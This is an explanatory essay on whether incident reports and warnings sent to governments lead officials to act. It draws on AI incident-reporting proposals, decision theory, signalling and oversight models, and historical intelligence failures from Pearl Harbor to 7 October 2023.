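# Whether reporting incidents to governments changes what officials do

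## From a report to an official decision: terms and the question

An incident report is an account of something that has already happened, sent to a body outside the reporter's own team, often a government agency. Pilots file them after near-collisions, drug makers after unexpected side effects, and nuclear operators after leaks. Legislators have recently begun to ask for them from companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, the kind of system that can write, code or answer questions in almost any field. California has since passed its own law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information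 and judged that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while sixteen had them for monitoring signs of risk.

People who argue for reporting expect officials to read the reports and act on them, but often don't say what the officials should do. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 academic and policy articles on AI incident reporting and found that 14 did not discuss what should happen after a report arrived. Scholars of war and diplomacy have worried about the gap between warning and response for much longer, as in George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997). The Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response* says that early warning systems for conflict, even robust ones, rarely bring about timely political action. That judgement is about wars, where prevention is costly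 and officials have much else to deal with, so it may not apply to a faulty medical device or a misbehaving AI model.

The main question is whether a report changes what officials do. Related questions are whether several reports that agree make action more likely, and how much the answer depends on who has the power to decide, what that person could gain or lose, and how many earlier warnings came to nothing.

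### The steps, with an invented report

For a report of an event to lead to an official act, someone must first detect the event and decide to report it. The report must then be received, assessed and passed to someone with the power to act. Much can go wrong along the way. In an invented example, a nurse on a night shift finds that an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, has been running at twice that rate. She stops it before the patient is harmed.

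She first has to notice that something odd has happened. If she assumes she mistyped the rate, the process stops at detection.

If she does suspect the pump, she must decide whether to tell anyone. The event was a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. Laws that require reporting generally set a reporting threshold, a legal test that an event must meet before anyone has to report it. Wei and Heim observe that mandatory schemes mostly cover only grave harm, such as death or serious injury. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The nurse is therefore probably free to keep quiet, and she may fear blame if she speaks, which Wei and Heim name as a main reason individuals do not report. If she does speak, she may complain to the wrong party. A European Commission poll in their review asked consumers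 where they took problems with products, and 81% had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

Suppose she writes to the national medicines agency. The agency is the receiver, the office she addressed the report to. The reporting channel is the whole route from her to the agency and on to whoever can act. Channels can fail for mundane reasons. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) describes an outbreak of diarrhoea in a camp in Thailand that health officials detected late because charity workers there had been using the wrong channels to reach them. In American cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 separate reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, run by 22 federal agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, by contrast,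 is a single point of contact whose staff forward each report to the agency concerned.

An engineer at the agency reads the nurse's letter and has to decide whether it deserves a superior's time. It may be one of several hundred that week, most of them about flat batteries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls it critical to weigh a report's reliability against the resources needed to process it. A second letter from another hospital would help because it would be corroboration, which means support from a report that does not rest on the same source. A letter from the nurse's manager would not help, because the manager heard the story from her. The rules for assessing reports of AI incidents are new. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes eight criteria for passing an incident upward, and its survey of the field found no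 earlier work that had tested the reliability of such criteria on real incidents.

The engineer may be convinced but still be unable to recall the pumps. A recall requires a decision right, the recognised power to take a given action, which in the invented country belongs to the agency's director. Some governments deliberately separate the body that receives reports from the one that makes decisions. NASA collects confidential safety reports from American aviation staff on behalf of the aviation regulator, and Wei and Heim attribute part of the reporters' trust to the fact that NASA does not regulate airlines. This arrangement brings in more candid reports, but someone else then has to act on them.

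The director decides last and can still say no. Her receptivity is her readiness to believe a warning and act on it, and it depends on more than evidence. Henry Kissinger is said to have told his analysts, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The law sometimes limits her choice. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act explicitly gives authorities the task of responding to serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, for instance by recalling them from the market, but leaves comparable action on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to the European Commission's discretion. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, after which the agency would coordinate containment if necessary. The deadline applies to the company, and someone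 must still judge whether containment is necessary.

Researchers have timed these steps most plainly in public health. Under the 7-1-7 target, health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day, and complete a set of early responses within seven more. Watakulsin and colleagues applied the target to 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Detection was on time in 85% of events, notification in 73% and response in 83%, but only half of the events met all three targets, roughly as expected if each step failed independently of the others (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 is about 0.52). *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, an earlier study of 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, had lower figures for each step, with 54% for detection, 71% for notification and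 49% for response.

Thailand's most dangerous diseases are an exception. Officials detected only 71% of those outbreaks on time, but notification then met its target in 95% of cases and response in 99%. Thai law requires notification of these diseases within three hours and investigation within twelve. The diseases are also frightening, so one cannot tell from the figures whether officials acted quickly because of the law or because of fear. All of these figures cover only events that were eventually recorded, so they leave out outbreaks that nobody ever reported.

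Intelligence scholars use a coarser division. A book discussed in the CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) separates Type A failures, in which an intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat, from Type B failures, in which policymakers do not act on the warning. The nurse's letter in the engineer's tray does not fit either type very well, because she has communicated her warning but nobody with the power to act on it has turned it down.

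### Reports, warnings and false alarms

A warning is a statement that something harmful may happen, made so that someone can prevent it or prepare for it. An incident report describes something that has already happened. One letter can do both, and the nurse's does if she adds that other pumps of the same model may have the same fault. The two parts of her letter need different checks, because the pump's log will show whether it ran too fast on the night of the incident but not whether another pump will do so next month.

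This makes it hard to judge whether a warning was correct. A false alarm is a warning after which the predicted harm does not occur, so a warning that prevents the harm can count as a false alarm. If the director recalls the pumps and no patient dies, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the recall saved lives or the first fault was a fluke. This problem affects research on warning fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings because they have received many or because earlier ones were false alarms. Some of the alarms an official remembers as false may have prevented harm.

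Sources also define "incident" differently. The World Internet Conference applies the word to events in which an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. *Name it to tame it*, which presents the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. If a case like the nurse's involved an AI system instead of the pump, only Wei and Heim would call it an incident, so a count of incidents means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

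### A scale of official action

"The government acted" can mean that a clerk asked a question or that a ministry rewrote the law. A rough scale keeps these apart.

| Level | Official action | In the case of the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No response | The agency files the letter |
| 1 | Request for more information | The engineer asks the hospital for the pump's log |
| 2 | Investigation | Inspectors test the pump and visit the manufacturer |
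| 3 | Alert to others | The agency writes to every hospital that owns the model |
| 4 | Binding order | The director orders a recall |
| 5 | Change of rule | The ministry requires a speed alarm on all new pumps |

The levels rank how far officials commit themselves, and officials need not go through them in order. A prudent agency may alert hospitals before it has finished, or even begun, investigating. Level 4 also includes decisions outside regulation that commit money or people, such as releasing disaster relief or mobilising troops. An office without regulatory powers can usually go no higher than an alert. Wei and Heim sort what receivers do into sharing information with trusted parties, disclosing it to the public or those affected, auditing, and regulatory action. The scale combines the first two as alerts and adds a small first step, asking a question.

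Level 0 includes cases that outsiders can't tell apart. The engineer may have read the letter and rejected it for sound reasons, or may never have opened it. A filed letter may also matter later, if a second one arrives and somebody remembers the first.

### What it takes to show that a report made the difference

Suppose the nurse writes in March and the director orders a recall in June. Saying that the report caused the recall means that without it, the director would have ordered the recall later or not at all. Let T₁ be the date of the recall and T₀ the date it would have happened if the nurse had not reported. The report's effect is the time saved, T₀ − T₁. This is zero if the director would have ordered the recall on the same date anyway, and infinite if she would never have ordered it. Researchers can observe T₁, but they have to infer T₀ from other evidence, such as similar cases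 in which nobody reported, or internal papers that show what the director knew and when she changed her mind.

If two patients also died at another hospital in April and a newspaper ran the story in May, the nurse's report, the deaths or the article could have moved the director to act. The deaths prompted the article and will also have prompted more reports. The journalist may have got the story from the nurse, or from the director, who had already decided on a recall and wanted the public to know why. An agency that never read the reports it received would still order more recalls in years with more reports, provided that its staff read the newspapers. The effect of corroboration is also hard to isolate, since a worse fault produces both more reports that agree and more pressure to act.

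The best-known attempt to isolate one of these factors concerns publicity. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, examined about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The decision right is unusually clear in this case, because the main American relief office helps only if the US ambassador or head of mission in the country (or, where there is no mission, an assistant secretary of state) declares a disaster. The office helped in about a fifth of cases. Severe disasters attract both news coverage and relief, so the two would go together even if coverage had no effect on officials. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two things that affect coverage of a disaster but not the need for relief, the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories.

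Two Indian storms illustrate the idea. One struck in May 1999, on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta, and reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. American network news did not cover it, and its victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, in a quieter week for news, a storm killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The networks covered that one, the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and relief followed. Across their whole sample, after allowing for the numbers killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg found that officials were less likely to declare a disaster during the Olympics or when other big stories filled the news.

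The inference depends on the Olympics affecting relief decisions only through the news. If embassy staff were watching the Games instead of reading cables, part of the effect would come from distraction. Eisensee and Strömberg also leave open how coverage influences officials, for example through lobbying by the public or the hope of good publicity. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that reports alone are enough. It is hard to believe that the embassy in India had heard of only one of those storms, although the study does not measure what embassies knew. If it had heard of both, the decisions differed even though the information was much the same.

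A study that used reports the way the Olympics study used news would need something that changes whether people report without changing the harm itself. New reporting laws come close, but they may also reduce the harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. They suggest that the duty probably deterred companies from careless practices. A reporting law could have this benefit even if no official acted on any report.

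No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these problems. Formal models derive what self-interested reporters and officials would do under stated assumptions, which identifies conditions to look for. Case studies of ignored warnings can establish from archives and inquiries who knew what on which day. Comparing heeded warnings with ignored ones corrects for the bias of studying only failures. Histories of repeated complaints to agencies that had the power to act show what can hold officials back besides a lack of authority. Standing reporting systems provide figures over many years, and comparing receivers that can order a recall with those that can only recommend one bears directly on what a decision right adds. Experiments on officials come closest to observing T₀ because the researcher randomly chooses who gets the warning, but the stakes are seldom real. The AI incidents and reporting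 laws of 2025 and 2026 provide the most direct evidence about AI, but there are only a handful of cases and their consequences are still unfolding.

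## What theory predicts about corroboration, incentives and authority

### How many reports are enough

Suppose the director of a medicines agency thinks there is a 1% chance that a model of pump has a dangerous fault. Nurses sometimes mistype rates, so the agency also receives reports of sound models running too fast. Suppose too that a report is five times as likely if the fault is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each report then multiplies the odds of a fault by five. The odds start at 1 to 99, so one report raises them to 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 5%. A director who declines to order a recall after one report may therefore be reasoning well.

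Her decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose a recall costs $3 million whether or not the fault is real, and prevents $10 million of harm if it is. If p is the probability of a fault, the recall prevents an expected p × $10 million of harm, so it is worth ordering when p exceeds 0.3. In general, an official should act when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent if the fault is real.

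The official's ratio can differ from the public's. The director may bear the whole cost of a recall, through her budget and her dealings with angry manufacturers, but only half the loss, because most of the harm falls on strangers. Her ratio is then 3/5, or 0.6.

| Independent reports | Odds of a fault | Probability | Recall if the bar is 0.3? | Recall if the bar is 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | No | No |
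| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% | No | No |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% | No | No |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% | Yes | Yes |

After three reports, two officials who agree on every fact can still make different decisions because one has less to lose from inaction. If the director bore less than 30% of the loss, the ratio of her cost of acting to her loss from inaction would exceed 1, and she would not order a recall even if she were certain. If she bore all of the loss but only a tenth of the cost, the ratio would be 0.03, and a single letter would be enough for her to act. The engineer has no authority to order a recall, however many reports he reads, so he can only try to persuade her.

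The table assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that one report makes another no more likely once we know whether the fault exists. Three letters that all repeat one nurse's story count as one report and leave the probability at 5%. Officials often can't tell whether reports are independent, and even a small chance that they aren't can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a report has a 50% chance of arriving if the fault is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, and the director thinks there is a 10% chance that all three letters go back to one person. The probability of a fault is then about 13% instead of 56%. Three separate mistakes would be a one-in-a-thousand coincidence, while one mistake repeated by two other people is much more likely, so a false alarm backed by three letters is probably a copied one. A telephone call to find out where the letters came from could be more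 useful to her than a fourth letter. Even separate sources don't prevent errors if analysts interpret every report using the same mistaken assumption, as Israeli intelligence did before the 1973 war.

By comparison, disagreement about the starting probability matters less. A director who began at 0.1% instead of 1% would need four independent reports to pass the 0.3 bar, only one more than before. Past false alarms can make a bigger difference. If they have persuaded her that a report is only twice as likely when the fault is real as when it isn't, she needs six reports even if she starts at 1%. Discounting reports in this way would count as warning fatigue, but it would also be a sensible use of experience. Experiments are needed to find out whether real officials discount by the right amount.

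The rule also applies to steps short of a recall. Asking the hospital for the pump's log takes almost no effort, so one report is enough to justify it, and the answer may resolve the question. If officials follow the rule, early reports should lead to questions and inspections, and orders should come only after corroboration. The rule is weakest where the numbers it requires are unknown. The agency can estimate them from its files for a familiar device, but the director has to guess at all of them for a new kind of danger.

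### Senders who want something

The calculation so far leaves out the sender's motives. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender and a receiver who want different things. The sender learns a fact and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can lie without penalty, and the receiver cannot check the message.

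Columbia University lecture slides illustrate the result with an example in which the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it prefers. The number could be the severity of a fault. The agency wants its response to match the severity exactly, while a hospital wants a response that is 0.1 stronger. If the agency believed the hospital's figures, the hospital would add 0.1 to each. The agency would foresee this and subtract 0.1, the hospital would then add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

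The hospital can still usefully say "minor" or "serious". In one equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), "minor" means a severity below 0.3 and "serious" means anything above. The agency responds with the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A hospital that sees a severity of exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the words. It prefers to say "minor" below 0.3 and "serious" above, so it has no reason to lie. If the two sides' preferred responses differ by only 0.05, three categories are possible. If they differ by 0.25 or more, the hospital's messages carry no information.

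Crawford and Sobel showed that under standard assumptions messages always amount to ranges like these. Under further assumptions, they also showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if the two sides settle on the equilibrium with the most categories. Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* corrects false statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. An equilibrium with a single category also always exists. If an agency ignores every letter, senders have no reason to choose their words carefully, and the agency is then right to ignore the letters. Distrust can therefore persist even between parties who want nearly the same thing.

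If the model is right, officials should adjust their response more finely to reports from senders whose aims are close to their own. They should also learn more from a message that goes against the sender's interest. In the example, "minor" from a hospital that favours strong responses narrows the severity to a range 0.3 wide, while "serious" leaves a range of 0.7. Similarly, two letters from parties who would both profit from a recall provide less corroboration than two from parties with no stake, because each interested party might have written anyway.

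In government, the assumption that people can lie undetected and without consequence will often fail. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misrepresentation in some of them has consequences for the sender. Inspectors can read the pump's log, and in many countries a false statement to a regulator is an offence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes an opposite tradition, going back to Grossman and Milgrom, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Incident reports probably fall between these extremes. Inspectors have no log to check a warning about next month against, so Crawford and Sobel's model should fit warnings better than reports of past events.

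### Penalties for silence

A legislature that wants more reports may punish people who fail to file them. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) used the example of money laundering to show how this can backfire. American banks must send the government a report on any activity they consider suspicious, and law enforcement agencies use the reports to choose what to investigate. The government fines banks for failing to report transactions that later turn out to be suspect, but not for reporting innocent customers.

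In the model, a bank first decides whether to pay to monitor a transaction. If it does, it sees a high or low signal and decides whether to report. The government sees only whether a report has come in, then chooses how hard to investigate. Its optimal effort, measured as the probability of discovering the truth, is qρh/2k, where q is the probability of laundering given what the government has seen, ρh is the harm that a prosecution would prevent, and k measures the cost of investigating. Effort therefore rises smoothly with the evidence and the stakes, which makes this a graded version of the threshold rule.

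The numbers from the pump example also fit this model. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, a high signal is five times as likely for a laundered transaction as for an honest one, and a low signal is five times as likely for an honest transaction as for a laundered one. A bank that reports only high signals will report about 17% of its transactions. The probability of laundering then rises to about 5% for a reported transaction and falls to 0.2% for an unreported one, so the government investigates reported transactions about 24 times as hard. If the bank reports everything, a report leaves the probability at 1%.

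A bank might still report every transaction, because a low signal never rules out laundering. Suppose, with invented figures, that filing a report costs the bank $50 and that investigators would uncover 2% of the laundering in unreported transactions. After a low signal, the expected fine for not reporting is 0.002 × 0.02 × the fine. This exceeds $50 if the fine is above about $1.24 million, so the bank would then report every transaction. If monitoring costs $20 a transaction, a fine below about $172,000 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank.

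Between those two limits, the bank reports selectively and its reports are useful. That range disappears if filing costs too little compared with monitoring, so Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harder when the harm is greater, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine becomes a stronger threat. Society does worse when a bank reports everything than when it reports nothing, because investigators learn nothing either way but the bank that reports everything has also paid for monitoring and filing.

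As penalties for not reporting rise, reports should keep rising, while prosecutions should first rise and then fall. Takáts found American figures up to 2004 consistent with this. But in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections of Italian banks increased reporting and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

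The first assumption I would doubt is that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists. This assumption is easy to question even in banking.

A suspicious activity report runs to three pages, and staff or software can sort the alarming ones from the routine. But sorting takes time, and the model assumes investigators always have enough. An agency with a small staff could miss good reports even if every report were informative. The model also applies only where people risk more by staying silent than by reporting. The nurse risks blame only if she reports, so she is likely to report too little.

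### The right to decide and the power to decide

Even when a report is informative, the person who reads it is often not the person who decides. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that a country's president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

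Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects or none. At first neither knows what the projects would bring, but each can spend effort to find out. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because his aims overlap with hers and she might choose something worse by herself. If neither finds out, they choose no project.

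Let E be the probability that the superior becomes informed and e the probability that the subordinate does. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the superior's expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where B is her gain from her own favourite project and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Suppose the superior is a director who has time to become informed about one case in five, and the subordinate is an engineer who becomes informed about seven in ten. The director then makes the actual decision in 20% of cases, the engineer makes it in 56% (0.8 × 0.7), and the remaining 24% end in inaction, although the director has the formal right to decide all of them.

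An office that can only recommend may in effect decide, if the official above it usually accepts its advice. This qualifies the earlier claim that no number of reports is enough without the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains real authority when his superior has too much to supervise or when a decision is urgent, because she then has less opportunity to investigate for herself.

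Close supervision has drawbacks too. An engineer who expects the director to overrule him has less reason to study the pump. He may also withhold information from her. In the model, a subordinate shares information that would help his superior investigate only if he gains more from her knowing it than he loses by giving up control. When their aims differ widely, he keeps it to himself, so a report can fail to reach the director because the engineer fears what she would do with it.

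One way to test the theory is to see whether superiors approve recommendations more often when they are busy, hurried or close in outlook to their advisers. How often they overrule subordinates is harder to interpret. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates withhold proposals they know will be rejected, so a domineering superior might rarely have to reject one.

The theory is less convincing when it assumes that a superior who knows little will approve what she is offered. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that this follows from their particular payoffs, under which she is no worse off with her subordinate's favourite project than with none. A needless recall, however, could leave a director much worse off than no recall. If she doesn't understand the fault, refusing or waiting may look safer than signing. The engineer could then still stop a report by not passing it on, but his recommendation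 would not be enough to get the pumps recalled.

### Legislators who wait for complaints

The legislators who gave the agency its powers have even less time than the director to study pumps. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that members of the US Congress reasonably leave most oversight to others. The paper uses the term "police patrols" for active supervision, such as reading agency documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With the alternative, "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the standing to challenge agencies in court, and then waits for them to complain.

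In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik bases the argument on three assumptions: Congress can choose between the two kinds of oversight, its members want re-election and so seek credit and avoid blame, and agencies act as agents of Congress. Members should therefore prefer fire alarms, because complainants carry most of the burden of monitoring and members spend their time on problems that voters care about. Congress can therefore look idle while keeping agencies under control. The original argument was verbal, and Lupia and McCubbins (1994) later formalized it in *Learning from Oversight*.

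Complaints might also work without anyone acting on them. Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that an agency expecting an alarm may avoid the conduct that would set it off. A researcher who counted only hearings and orders would miss this effect.

Cameron and Gordon also describe later work that makes fire alarms look less dependable. Prendergast studied complainants with a stake in the outcome. A client complains when an agency wrongly denies a benefit but keeps quiet when it wrongly grants one. By the same logic, a manufacturer will object to a needless recall, while patients who need a recall may not know that their pumps are faulty. Legislators who hear only from the manufacturer will push the agency to be cautious about ordering recalls. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues more broadly that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent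 when the signals reaching the politicians who oversee them are too coarse for the subject's complexity.

In American courts, a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court to a questionable ruling. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec found that if the dissenter's views are too extreme, she may dissent over deviations that the Court would rather let pass, and the Court may start to ignore her. Unlike the banks in Takáts's model, which send too many reports because they fear fines, the judge dissents too often because she cares more about deviations than the Court does, so lower penalties would not change her behavior.

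McCubbins and Schwartz's argument implies that legislators' attention would follow complaints more closely than the severity of harm. If two faults were equally dangerous, legislators would hold a hearing on the one whose victims are organised and vote. They would give little attention to harm that is spread thinly, or that its victims cannot trace to a cause, even if an agency's files record it.

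The doubtful step is the legislator's decision to act once an alarm is raised. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that scholars know far less about legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that bring complaints to them. A legislator who wants to be re-elected has more reason to help a constituent with a grievance than to press for action against a harm that has not yet occurred, because voters may never credit her with preventing it. Fire alarms may therefore work better for incident reports, which come with a victim, than for warnings.

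## Case studies of intelligence warnings that were not acted on

Several of the worst surprise attacks of the past century followed accurate warnings, and official inquiries have since established in unusual detail who received them. These cases suggest that weak incentives may not be the main cause of official inaction. If they were, officials should act on warnings of attack more often than on most other warnings, because a national leader has strong reasons to prevent a military attack, while a legislator may gain little by preventing a harm that voters would never have noticed.

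### Two surprises in 1941

In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, cabled Washington that he had heard from the Peruvian envoy that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, if relations broke down. Naval intelligence forwarded the story to Admiral Husband Kimmel, the new commander of the fleet there, but told him it did not believe the story. In October American codebreakers, who could read Japan's diplomatic cipher, translated a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships inside the harbour. Officers in Washington did not send it to Kimmel. Both reports concerned Pearl Harbor and came from unrelated sources, but most other evidence pointed to South-East Asia, which Japan also attacked.

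On 27 November the Navy Department sent Kimmel what it called a war warning, which listed the Philippines and Borneo among the likely targets but not Hawaii. General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, received a similar message. He thought sabotage was the main danger and replied that he had alerted his troops against it. Nobody in Washington told him he had misunderstood. On the morning of 7 December, just over an hour before the bombing, a destroyer attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance, and Kimmel waited for confirmation. Radar operators then detected a large group of aircraft, which a junior officer took for American bombers due from California. Kimmel and Short could have ordered more patrols and a higher alert without asking Washington. The joint committee of Congress that investigated the attack concluded in 1946 that they had made errors of judgement but were not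 derelict in their duty.

Many sources warned Joseph Stalin that Germany would invade the Soviet Union, as it did on 22 June 1941. They included Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo with friends in the German embassy; informants in two Berlin ministries; the British and American governments; and Soviet border troops. Most of these sources knew nothing of one another. Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, summarised many of the reports in March and concluded that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. In mid-June, when an informant in the German air ministry reported that preparations for an attack were complete, Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report calling the man a disinformer.

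Only Stalin could order full readiness, and he refused his generals' requests for it because he feared provoking Germany. Late on 21 June he approved an alert that told units not to respond to provocations, but many received it only after the attack had begun. Barton Whaley's *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) puts much of the blame on German deception, which encouraged Stalin to expect an ultimatum before any attack. No public inquiry followed, so historians have had to rely on memoirs and on archives that opened decades later.

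### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the failure, found that military intelligence had received numerous warning reports in the preceding days. The reports came from military intelligence's own collectors and from other agencies (*Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, another translation of the Commission's findings). Egyptian and Syrian forces along the two fronts were larger than any Israel had seen there. In late September, King Hussein of Jordan had also told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position for war.

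Analysts interpreted all this through what Israelis called "the conception", the assumption that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. Egypt still lacked the aircraft, so they concluded that the Syrian deployment was defensive and that the Egyptian one was an exercise, like others Egypt had held. An alert that spring had ended without a war, which may have made later warnings less persuasive.

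More reports of the same kind could do little to disprove the theory that Egypt was only holding an exercise. An army moves tanks and bridging equipment to the front whether it is preparing an attack or a realistic exercise. If tank sightings are equally likely in either case, then by Bayes' rule even a hundred of them do not change the odds of war. The analysts needed evidence that would be unlikely if Egypt were only holding an exercise. They got it on 4 and 5 October, when the Soviet Union began to fly its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. The Commission found that the analysts' confidence began to weaken on the morning of Friday 5 October, but they continued to rate the probability of war as "low", or even "lower than low".

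Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had assured the army that he could always give it enough notice to call up the reserves. The Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Commanders had relied on it so heavily that they had no detailed plan for the regular army to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. A commander who believed the promise could also treat the lack of an alert from Zeira as evidence of safety.

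Superiors reprimanded an intelligence officer who had warned that Syria would attack, according to the Commission protocols described in Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. In testimony published by Israel National News, Tzvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said officials had withheld information from Meir while they debated whether they were seeing a war or an exercise. "We didn't want to give the Prime Minister an incomplete report," he explained. This left Meir with an assessment but little sense of how strongly some officials disagreed with it.

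Zeira, the intelligence chief, could assess the threat but not mobilise anyone. The chief of staff, David Elazar, could recommend a call-up, which needed political approval. The Commission thought he should have recommended a partial one at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even though Egypt's and Syria's intentions were still unclear. In effect, it judged that the stakes justified acting even at a low probability of war. At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, Zeira reported, based on fresh intelligence, that war would begin at 18:00. Meir ordered full mobilisation within hours of this specific warning, despite what the Commission called "weighty political considerations", but the attack came four hours earlier than Zeira had predicted, and the reserves were not ready.

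The Commission recommended removing Elazar and Zeira from their posts. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had no duty to take precautions beyond those his generals recommended. Yitzhak Rabin, who was labour minister at the time, later said he could not accept blaming the military unless the politicians shared the blame (Al-Monitor, 2013).

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

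In the summer of 2001, American intelligence agencies received many reports that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. Most gave no location or pointed abroad. On 6 August, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence briefing contained an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, it was the 36th item that year on Osama bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. Bush told the Commission that he had understood the item as historical. The Commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the possibility again before the attacks of 11 September, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

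More specific leads stayed in separate offices. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested in a memo that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but no manager at headquarters saw it before the September 11 attacks. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had alarmed his instructors, but headquarters staff decided they lacked the evidence to seek a warrant to search his belongings. CIA officers learned in early 2000 that a future hijacker held an American visa, but did not put him on a watchlist until late August 2001.

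The three leads were independent, so they would have corroborated one another, but nobody had all three. Bush and his cabinet could have ordered tighter airport security. Officials did no more than open separate investigations and send airlines general alerts, which are levels 2 and 3 on the scale of official action.

### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence had versions of Hamas's attack plan for years before the group killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. *'Jericho Wall'*, a Ynetnews article named after Israel's code name for the plan, reports that intelligence officers found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. The plan was to overrun the Gaza Division, which guards the border, and attack nearby bases and communities. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 but took no additional measures. The most extreme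 scenario that Southern Command, the regional headquarters, had prepared for was several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The army now estimates that about 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches, according to JNS.

Some of the people who most needed to know about Hamas's attack plan were unaware of it. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he first heard of it in late October 2023, after the attack. Shlomi Binder, who ran the army's operations division, was never briefed on it, according to a classified inquiry described in Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. Several senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 one, so they treated a plan that Hamas had been developing for years as new and could not see that the later version corroborated the earlier one.

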